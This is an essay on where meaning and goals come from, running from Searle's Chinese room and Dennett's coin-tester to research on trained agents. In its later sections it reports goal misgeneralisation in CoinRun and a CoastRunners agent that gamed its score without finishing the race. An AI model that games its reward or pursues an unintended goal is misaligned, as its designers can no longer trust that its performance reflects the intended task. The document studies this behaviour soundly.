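The philosopher John Searle found McCarthy's view absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes his account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and being given the list of three. Searle admired the courage of the answer. His 1980 paper introduced the Chinese room argument, which denies that running a program is enough for understanding. In it, he argued that the study of the mind starts from facts, including the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that cannot distinguish people from thermostats in this way fails from the start.

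Defenders of the other view can reply that science sometimes overturns what everybody took for a fact, such as that whales are fish. But biologists had good evidence about whales, including how they breathe and feed their young, whereas McCarthy appeals to convenience, which he concedes is slight. Searle's objection is less effective against Dennett, who separates people from thermostats, though only by degree. To refute him, Searle would need to show that the difference is one of kind, and the thermostat example alone does not show this.

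Stephen Stich objects to what the intentional stance implies about people. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s, he points out that an ideal intentional system believes whatever it ought to believe, including everything that follows from its other beliefs. Such a system cannot reason badly, yet common sense routinely ascribes faulty reasoning to people. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him too little change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him of two cents.

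Dennett might say that such cases force us back to the design stance, a reply Stich calls the hard line. The soft line starts from perfect rationality and allows for particular weaknesses. Stich prefers the soft line but thinks we can do without the ideal of rationality. In his view, we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves, and because we make mistakes in arithmetic too, we can easily understand a boy who does. Dennett had already said that one begins with perfect rationality and revises downwards, so the objection applies mostly to his bolder statements.

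The lemonade stand also shows a difference between the boy and a thermostat. If a lamp warms the sensor, we can say that the thermostat falsely believes the room to be warm. But if the thermostat reads 17°C and still fails to turn on the heating, we say that it is broken and look for a loose wire, rather than saying that it has reasoned badly.

In Stich's other example, some "people" turn out to be puppets that Martians control from a distance. Dennett had granted that we would then no longer regard them as believers, yet their behaviour would be just as easy to predict from the intentional stance as before. Stich infers that our ordinary idea of belief is partly about what produces behaviour. One could reply that the stance still works but we have applied it to the wrong object, since the beliefs belong to the Martians. That seems right, but we could discover it only by looking at how the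 puppets work, so predictive success would not be enough to tell us what has the beliefs.

### Triangles that chase and bully

People ascribe goals even without a good theory of what goals are. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the actions of living things, in most cases people and in two cases birds. In a typical story, the large triangle is a bully who fights the small one and chases the disc.

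The shapes had no goals, so people's readiness to ascribe goals to something is very weak evidence that it has any. Lightning has none either, yet an electrician once told Dennett that it "always wants to find the best way to ground". But this doesn't show that such descriptions are always wrong, because people also understand one another by ascribing goals, with a great deal of success. The students also saw a pattern that was really there, because Heider and Simmel had arranged the shapes' movements for purposes of their own.

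The experiment is weaker evidence against Dennett's view than against the view of someone who relies on first impressions. Dennett's criterion is whether ascribing beliefs and desires gives good predictions, and the students were describing what they had already seen. A fairer test would be to stop the film halfway, ask viewers what the large triangle will do next, and compare their answers with predictions based only on speeds and directions. Later formal measures of goal-directedness rely on similar comparisons. The comparison is easy to make for the thermostat, and someone who knows only its two switching temperatures will predict its behaviour at least as well as someone who thinks about what it wants.

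## The coin-testing machine and the source of its meaning

A drinks machine contains a device that tests coins. When the device accepts a coin, it enters a particular state, and it seems natural to say that this state means "this coin is genuine". Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, asks where that meaning comes from. The state might be about something in its own right (original intentionality), or only because people use it that way, as with the needle of a fuel gauge (derived intentionality). Dennett thinks the machine's intentionality is clearly derived. He thinks the same is true of human thoughts, which many philosophers deny.

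### Quarters, slugs and balboas

Suppose an American firm builds the device to accept US quarters. Dennett calls it a "two-bitser", from the slang for 25 cents, and calls its accepting state Q. A quarter normally puts the device into Q, but so does a slug, a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight. The device also occasionally rejects a good quarter. Anyone would call these errors, but the slug produces Q by the same physical laws as the quarter, and a physicist who knew nothing about money could describe the device as a reliable detector of quarters and slugs. According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the device make it a detector of quarters, and therefore make it a mistake for a slug to cause Q.

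American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot distinguish the two coins. If someone ships the device to Panama and a drinks company there chooses it to accept quarter-balboas, the local coin becomes the right one and a US quarter becomes a slug, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

| Where the device is, and why | Coin that causes the state | What the state is about | Is it an error? |
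|---|---|---|---|
| United States, built for quarters | US quarter | A US quarter | No |
| United States, built for quarters | Slug or quarter-balboa | A US quarter | Yes |
| Panama, chosen for local coins | Quarter-balboa | A quarter-balboa | No |
| Panama, chosen for local coins | US quarter | A quarter-balboa | Yes |
| Panama, sent there by mistake | Quarter-balboa | Nothing yet | Neither |

Suppose the device arrives in Panama after ten years of detecting quarters in the United States, with about 1.4 million coins on its counter. When it accepts its first quarter-balboa, that could be a correct detection or a mistake carried over from its old job. Dennett, who agrees here with Ruth Millikan, thinks the answer depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If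 it arrived by accident, that acceptance means nothing, although people may soon notice how useful the device is and give it the new job.

### Borrowed meaning

Dennett once proposed the vending machine as a simple case of misrepresentation in a discussion with Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who thought that minds work by manipulating internal representations. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because, in his view, John Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality.

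Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, explains why people talk as if artefacts had minds. We say that an automatic door "knows when to open" because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so it feels natural to describe them as we describe ourselves. He thinks such talk proves nothing. An encyclopedia illustrates what he and Fodor have in mind. It contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and can read it. If the text is put into a computer that answers typed questions, the answers arrive faster, but their meaning still seems to come from people.

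Dennett remarks that this is a persuasive theme rather than an argument. He accepts the conclusion about the coin-tester but disagrees with Fodor and Searle about people. Suppose Jones, who has often seen horses, wakes up on a planet where there are only "schmorses", animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. He sees one through the window. Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about whether Jones wrongly thinks it is a horse or rightly thinks it is a schmorse, even if nobody can discover which. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, just as there is no hidden fact about the coin-tester that arrives in Panama by accident.

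Dennett adapts a more convincing example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas of this general chemical kind. They know no chemistry, nothing they have said or done favours either meaning, and it is hard to see what else could settle the matter. The example shows that some human thoughts may have no exact content, but not that human thoughts have no content of their own, since the same people would certainly be wrong if they called a bucket of water glug.

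Dennett suspects that people resist his view mainly because they feel they know directly what they mean. He cites Saul Kripke, who says that whether a machine malfunctions depends on its designer's intentions, but who sympathises with the idea that a person knows directly that he means addition by "plus". This feeling, though strong, is weak evidence about where the meaning comes from, because a person may know that he is thinking about addition without knowing what makes it a thought about addition.

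### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett also has an argument against the view that being an artefact rules out original intentionality. Suppose you want to live until 2401, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule. You cannot count on your descendants to look after it. You could install it somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but then it could not move if someone wanted to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

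In Dennett's thought experiment, you will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots with sleepers of their own and have to decide whether to compete or cooperate with them. It needs to monitor its own internal states and may be able to report on them. Some of its projects could last a century, and another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission. Yet everything about the robot derives from your wish to survive.

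1. If no artefact can have original intentionality, the robot has only derived intentionality, however well it plans.
2. Human beings are also survival machines. Richard Dawkins describes organisms as devices that natural selection has designed to preserve their genes, which cannot act quickly or intelligently for themselves.
3. People can ignore their genes' interests and choose other goals, but so can the robot abandon its owner's.
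4. So if the robot's intentionality is derived, human intentionality is derived in the same way.

Dennett acknowledges that it seems strange for our thoughts to get their meaning from genes, which are stupid and can't represent anything. He answers that our design comes from natural selection, which can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He concludes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, and that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

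Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) that Dennett seems to want four conclusions: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The second and third conclusions are also hard to reconcile, because it makes little sense to say that humans have only derived intentionality if it is no different from the original kind.

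Adams and Aizawa think that language and street signs get their meaning from thoughts. They note that even if thoughts got their meaning from language instead, something would still have meaning that did not come from something else. They also deny that any knowledge we might be born with consists of representations that our genes use. This seems to me the weak point in Dennett's argument.

The encyclopedia's content comes from people who already know things, whereas natural selection has no knowledge. Dennett himself calls it "blind and unrepresenting". So natural selection explains how our thoughts came about, but it does not make their meaning derived in the way the encyclopedia's is.

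Menary (2010) objects that later work by Adams and Aizawa relies on underived content without a theory of what gives a thought its content. That is a fair objection to their own view of the mind, but they do not need such a theory to find a gap in Dennett's argument.

The robot is still a problem for Fodor's remark about artefacts. An engineer decides what a coin-tester's accepting state is for, but if the robot makes a plan in 2300 to avoid a rival nobody had imagined, no engineer gave that plan its content. Although the robot's general mission comes from its owner, it does not follow that every later state gets its meaning from the owner too.

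### Searle's Chinese room

Searle has a separate reason for denying that computers understand anything. His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not, although the story never mentions whether he did. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

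Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch a story and another questions, and they call what he passes out answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. But he does not understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in roughly this form:

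1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running the program is not enough.

A program works on the form of symbols, or syntax. Searle holds that syntax alone can never supply semantics, which is what the symbols mean. In his view, any meaning the output has is in the minds of the people who write and use the program.

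He accepts that an artefact could think. In his view people are machines that think, and an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He allows that a system with a different chemistry might also think, and calls this an empirical question. But he denies that a program is enough by itself to produce thought, and compares it to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which does not make anyone wet. His argument therefore does not support the general claim that a thing made by people cannot have original intentionality.

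### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". He adds that if we credit a system with understanding because it turns inputs into suitable outputs, we may have to credit his stomach with understanding too.

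Searle's answer assumes that if something inside him understood Chinese, he would understand it too. The philosopher Jack Copeland questions this because parts of our brains may solve equations that help us catch a cricket ball, even though we could not solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if somebody asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would reflect the memories and opinions in the program rather than Searle's, so if anyone understood the questions, it would be someone other than Searle. These replies show that Searle's own ignorance of Chinese is not enough to prove that the room doesn't understand it, although they don't show that it does.

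The robot reply starts from the fact that the man in the room has no contact with hamburgers. It imagines the computer controlling a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can look at things and pick them up. Searle points out that this concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough for understanding. He then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and simply has more symbols to process.

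Fodor agreed with Searle that a program alone does not give a computer beliefs, but thought that the right causal connections to the world might. He argued that Searle had shown only that a man shuffling paper inside a robot is the wrong kind of connection. This is a good reply, but nobody had worked out what the right kind is. The coin-tester shows why this is difficult. Its connection is direct, since no person stands between the coin and state Q. But slugs and quarter-balboas have the same connection to Q, so something else must determine which of these causes Q is about.

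### Content from a history of selection

Fred Dretske approached the problem by asking what a signal indicates. When a doorbell works, its ringing indicates that somebody is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes it ring, the ringing doesn't indicate that, though it is still supposed to. For Dretske, a signal is false when it fails to indicate what it has the function of indicating. But people gave the doorbell its function, so its meaning depends on their intentions. To explain original intentionality, Dretske needed functions that don't come from anybody's intentions.

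Natural selection can provide functions. A damaged pineal gland, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, still has the function of secreting melatonin, just as a stopped clock is still for telling the time. Millikan explains the content of a representation by the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. For example, frogs have a mechanism that makes them snap at small dark moving things because this fed their ancestors when the things were insects. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet thrown by a scientist, we can say that its brain has misrepresented the pellet as food. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, regards this ability to explain error as an advantage of teleological theories over other naturalistic theories.

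Only the right kind of history gives a thing a function. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. But suppose a man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him stops him letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current keeps his grip in place, so on Wright's original definition the function of the grip is to let the current through. Later theories avoid this result by requiring a process of selection, in which some things persist or multiply because of what they do.

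Selection may still leave the content vague. The frog's signal could mean "insect", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and on the last reading the frog makes no mistake about the pellet. Many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because almost the only such patterns in nature are other animals facing the viewer. The signal might then mean "symmetry", "something is looking at you" or "predator". PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* names this indeterminacy as the main objection to the theories. Dennett accepts the indeterminacy and thinks there is no further fact about what the signal means. His response seems reasonable for frogs and fish, which don't need the distinctions we draw.

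### Content from learning

Dretske hoped that learning would make content more definite. On his account, an internal state can get the job of indicating something from the animal's own repeated experience. Fodor objected that, on this account, the animal can make mistakes only after the learning period is over, and that any line between learning and use is arbitrary because nothing marks the end of learning. He also objected that the account cannot cover representations an animal is born with. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are any innate beliefs. Dennett objected that evolution is trial and error too, so if learning can give a state its meaning, a species' history should be able to do the same.

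Dretske's appeal to learning extends to artefacts. He told Dennett that people could in principle "create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", though the artefact could not have it at the moment they made it. The survival robot might start with only the functions its engineers assigned and acquire others as it learned from its surroundings.

In a simpler imaginary case, engineers build a coin-tester with a microphone and a scale but do not program it with a way to recognise a quarter. After each coin they send a signal that indicates whether the device classified it correctly, and the device keeps settings that lead to correct classifications and changes the others. Months later they find an internal state that occurs when a coin rings at a certain pitch. None of them had thought of using pitch, but the state persisted because it helped to separate quarters from slugs. On an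 account like Dretske's, the state may now have the function of indicating that pitch. If a passing bicycle bell triggers the state, it misrepresents the coin by a standard that no designer set.

One could object that the engineers' intentions are still at work, because they decided which verdicts counted as right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a selection process can explain original content only if the process is not itself intentional. The objection is convincing for the accepting state. Had the engineers rewarded quarter-balboas, that state would have been about quarter-balboas, as it is when a franchise-holder chooses an ordinary coin-tester. The objection is less convincing for the pitch state. Customs officers decide what to reward when they train a dog to find drugs, but nobody infers that the dog's perception of the smell gets its content from the officers.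 Unlike the coin-tester, though, the dog had perceptions and needs before its training. So the comparison shows that a trainer's purposes need not make content derived, but it doesn't show that the coin-tester has content of its own. The same question arises for language models, whose internal states are far more complicated.

### The duplicate with no history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the chemicals there form an exact physical duplicate of a living person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* uses this example against theories like those of Millikan, Dretske, David Papineau and Karen Neander. Swampman walks, talks and laughs when tickled. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so these theories imply that none of his states are about anything when he first appears. They imply that he doesn't want coffee even if he says he does. Many people think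 this is obviously false, and conclude that content cannot depend on history.

A defender can reply that the theories are about what content really is, and that intuition is a poor guide to this. People recognised water long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and they would have been wrong to call another liquid water because it looked and tasted the same. The reply has some force, but a chemical test can reveal that mistake. No examination of Swampman's body or behaviour would distinguish him from an ordinary person, and his thoughts, if he has them, would explain his actions as well as ours explain our own.

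The objection is much weaker against a coin-tester. If lightning assembled one in a swamp and a quarter fell into it, few people would insist that its state really meant "quarter". Dennett would see no reason in principle to treat Swampman and the swamp coin-tester differently. Someone who thinks Swampman has thoughts but the swamp coin-tester has no meaningful states needs another explanation of the difference, such as Searle's appeal to the causal powers of brains.

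If the engineers load the trained coin-tester's settings into a thousand new machines, none of the new machines has learned anything. Unlike Swampman, though, they have their settings because of what those settings did in an earlier machine. On Millikan's account, they could therefore inherit that machine's functions, as a new clock inherits its function from earlier clocks. On an account that requires each individual to do its own learning, the copies would not have these functions until they had been trained themselves. A machine that got identical settings from a random number generator would sort coins equally well, but it would lack the history that either account requires.

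## Game-playing agents and goals acquired in training

The trained coin-tester is imaginary, but researchers have built programs that seem to acquire goals in training, and sometimes these are not the goals the designers intended. In the best-known case, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. AI researchers call such a program an agent, which does not by itself imply that it has a mind.

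### The moved coin

In CoinRun, the character starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a neural network to increase the reward the network collects. One part of the network, the actor, selects each move from the screen image. Another part, the critic, estimates future reward, and the algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor. Training took 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising one route.

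The trained agent was good at reaching the coin in levels of this kind. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong outcome. If the agent had started falling into pits after the researchers moved the coin, that would only have been a loss of skill.

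An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent did not go out of its way for a coin, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding lava and monsters.

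The mistake was fairly easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would collect them wherever they were placed.

Langosco and colleagues observed similar behaviour in other games. They trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had followed the colour and not the shape. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest it opened. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where nearly every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to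 collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

### Aim, reward and pursued outcome

These results are easier to understand if we distinguish what the designers want, what the training rewards and what the trained agent pursues. The designers' aim is a fact about people. The reward signal is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. What the agent pursues is whatever outcome its behaviour tends towards after training ends.

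| Game | Designers' aim | Reward signal | Outcome the agent seems to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Collect the coin | 10 points for touching the coin | Getting to the right |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | A reward for each chest | Collecting keys |
| CoastRunners | Win a race | The score shown in the game | A high score without finishing the race |

In CoastRunners, the reward did not match the aim. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, but the layout of the targets let it score highly without finishing. The reward in CoinRun did match the aim, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites it as evidence that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. The CoastRunners agent scored well on the reward it was trained on,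 whereas the CoinRun agent did badly on its own reward once the coin had moved.

In every CoinRun training level, running to the right earned the same reward as running to the coin, so the reward alone could not determine which one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn whichever behaviour is easier, and moving right was apparently easier to learn than recognising a coin.

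*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's actual score. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end in one level out of a hundred, and an agent that always runs to the right misses it there. This agent averages 9.9 points per level, compared with 10 for an agent that goes for the coin. Training that only roughly maximises the average may never remove such a small difference. The largest regret, however, is 10 points for the first agent and 0 for the second. In experiments with small grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the ideal policy. Such methods still need some training levels in which the coin is not at the right-hand end.

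### What the CoinRun agent wanted

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing the goal "move right". It might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or reacting to what was on the screen without pursuing any goal. We can test these possibilities by changing the level and comparing the agent's behaviour with what each predicts.

| What the agent might be doing | Coin in the middle of the level | End wall that lets the character through | Route that first leads left |
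|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing the coin | Goes to the coin | Stops at a coin beside the wall | Goes left if the coin is that way |
| Pursuing the end wall | Passes the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes left |
| Pursuing progress to the right | Passes the coin | Goes through | Goes left |
| Reacting by moving right and jumping at obstacles | Passes the coin | Goes through | Gets stuck |

The agent usually passed the coin, and when the researchers made the end wall passable, it went through all 114 times it reached the wall. This is good evidence that neither the coin nor the wall was its goal, but it does not show whether the agent pursues progress to the right or only reacts. A level where the agent must first go left to advance would be a better test, because it requires some plasticity.

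The agent may instead have wanted the coin but falsely believed that it was always at the far right. A person with this belief would still pick up a coin they saw earlier in the level. The agent did not, but perhaps it failed to recognise coins in unfamiliar places. The critic's estimates provide some evidence against this. On 950 pictures from different stages of the levels, the estimates were much higher near the end, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to them at any stage, even in its usual place. There is therefore little sign that the critic assigned value to the coin, though this is only indirect evidence about the actor.

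The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it. Two parts of one network had therefore learned different targets, so it is hard to identify one goal for the whole system.

The agent had no memory of earlier screens, so it could not make a plan and work out the details later, as Bratman's account of intention requires. We can say at most that it had a goal in the weak sense of behaving in a goal-directed way, and that this goal was not the coin.

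### Comparing agents with devices

Researchers have tried to make such judgements more exact. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea of explanatory stances into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. On the device hypothesis, it follows a table of reactions, such as "turn when there is a wall ahead". On the agent hypothesis, it has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If the two are equally likely at the start, then after observing some behaviour

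P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed moves, and *D* is the same average for the device hypotheses. In their test, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The table gives the negative logarithms of the two averages, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
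|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

For the path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means that the observed moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 99.9 per cent. The indirect path to the blue balloon shows that an agent need not be efficient, as long as a goal explains its moves better than a table of reactions.

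Langosco and colleagues used this method to define goal misgeneralisation. They generated paths that always led to the goal's old position after it had moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. The probability was only 0.07 for paths that were random until they met a memorised route. These were artificial paths in a grid, so the calculation supports the definition but does not prove that the CoinRun network was an agent.

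The method gives no clear answer for the thermostat, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a network that plays the board game Go, the agent description is much simpler, since the device description would be a huge list of numbers. Someone who found a short set of rules for the network's moves might reach a different verdict. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition of agency relative because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

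### Systems that would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions affected the world differently. It contrasts agents with objects such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock does not block the pipe *in order to* stop the water, and it would not change if someone replaced the pipe with a wider one.

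They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides in the opposite direction to its step. Its chance of reaching the cheese is

- 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it steps right, and
- 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 if it steps left.

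If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slid the wrong way three-quarters of the time, these figures would be reversed. A mouse that had learned about the ice would then step left to slide right, which would be good evidence that it cares where it ends up.

The method can also distinguish means from ends. Suppose an experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

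By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most trained networks. If someone swapped the left and right controls in CoinRun, the finished network would presumably keep using the old ones, but retraining would produce a different network. This resembles the view that a state gets its content from its training history, except that here the history accounts for goal-directedness.

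The definition seems too strict as a test of whether something is pursuing an outcome now. If someone connects a homing torpedo's rudder backwards, the torpedo will steer away from the ship, but this doesn't show that it wasn't pursuing ships before. The definition captures the more demanding ability to respond to how one's own actions work.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the formula is

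MEG = max over *m* of E[log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)].

*d* is what the system does in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does. Each *m* is a model of something that pursues the goal with a certain degree of reliability and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses whichever model predicts the system best. If the system makes several decisions, the formula adds their contributions.

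Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, and that cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, and a model predicts that it will do so with probability *q*. With logarithms to base 2, which give the score in bits, the model scores

*p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*) + 1.

The formula adds 1 at the end because a random guess between two options has a log probability of −1. The best model has *q* equal to *p*. If the mouse goes to the cheese nine times in ten, the score is 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) + 1, or about 0.53 bits.

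| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.53 |
| Eight times in ten | 0.28 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figure for eight times in ten is 0.19.)

The example shows why the formula needs models with different degrees of reliability. A model of a perfect cheese-seeker would assign zero probability to any wrong turn, so a single one would make its score minus infinity. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always reaches it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

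MEG measures skill as well as effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A system that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still count as fully goal-directed if it does the best it can. This measure seems closer to what people mean by trying, but researchers have to measure the system's abilities first.

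When the goal is unknown, researchers can calculate MEG for many candidate goals and take the highest score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a certain region of a grid. Its score for this official goal was 37.8 when the region was one square but only 18.9 when it was four squares, partly because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. The score for the best-fitting goal hardly changed, at about 34 and 35, because the program still went to the nearest squares. The best-fitting goal was therefore a narrower outcome than the one the reward specified.

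A similar search could be useful in CoinRun, but only with suitable levels. In the original training levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so "go right" and "get the coin" predict the same moves and get the same score. At a fork where the coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right, an agent that always goes right would score 1 bit for "go right" and 0 for "get the coin". If the coin were always on the left, both goals would score 1 bit, because the agent would reliably avoid the coin.

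### Intended effects and side effects

A system can reliably bring about an outcome without intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by whether an agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be at least as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

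In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose Bob values the money at 10 and the trouble of starting the fire at −2, and doesn't care about the car.

| What is guaranteed | Value to Bob of starting the fire | Value to Bob of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| He gets the money | 8 | 10 |
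| Alice's car is destroyed | 8 | 0 |

Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect. This does not excuse him. The law sometimes recognises "indirect intent", which covers side effects that a person knew were almost certain, but Ward and colleagues leave it out of their definition.

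Some actions have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice may give to charity to help people, look generous and reduce her tax, but she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore lets a set of outcomes be guaranteed together, but requires the smallest set that would remove her reason to give. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, is not part of that set.

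The definition refers to what the agent believes and values, which is hard to determine from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. When they applied this test to CoinRun, the original agent still went on to the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

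The conclusion about the original agent is convincing, but the one about the second agent is less secure. The behavioural test matches the definition only if the system does as well as possible under every such change, and Ward and colleagues admit that real systems may not. By the same loose test, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it turns the heating off if someone lights a fire. The conclusion about the second agent is also hard to reconcile with Kenton and colleagues' view that a finished network of this kind is generally not an agent.

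### What the measures settle

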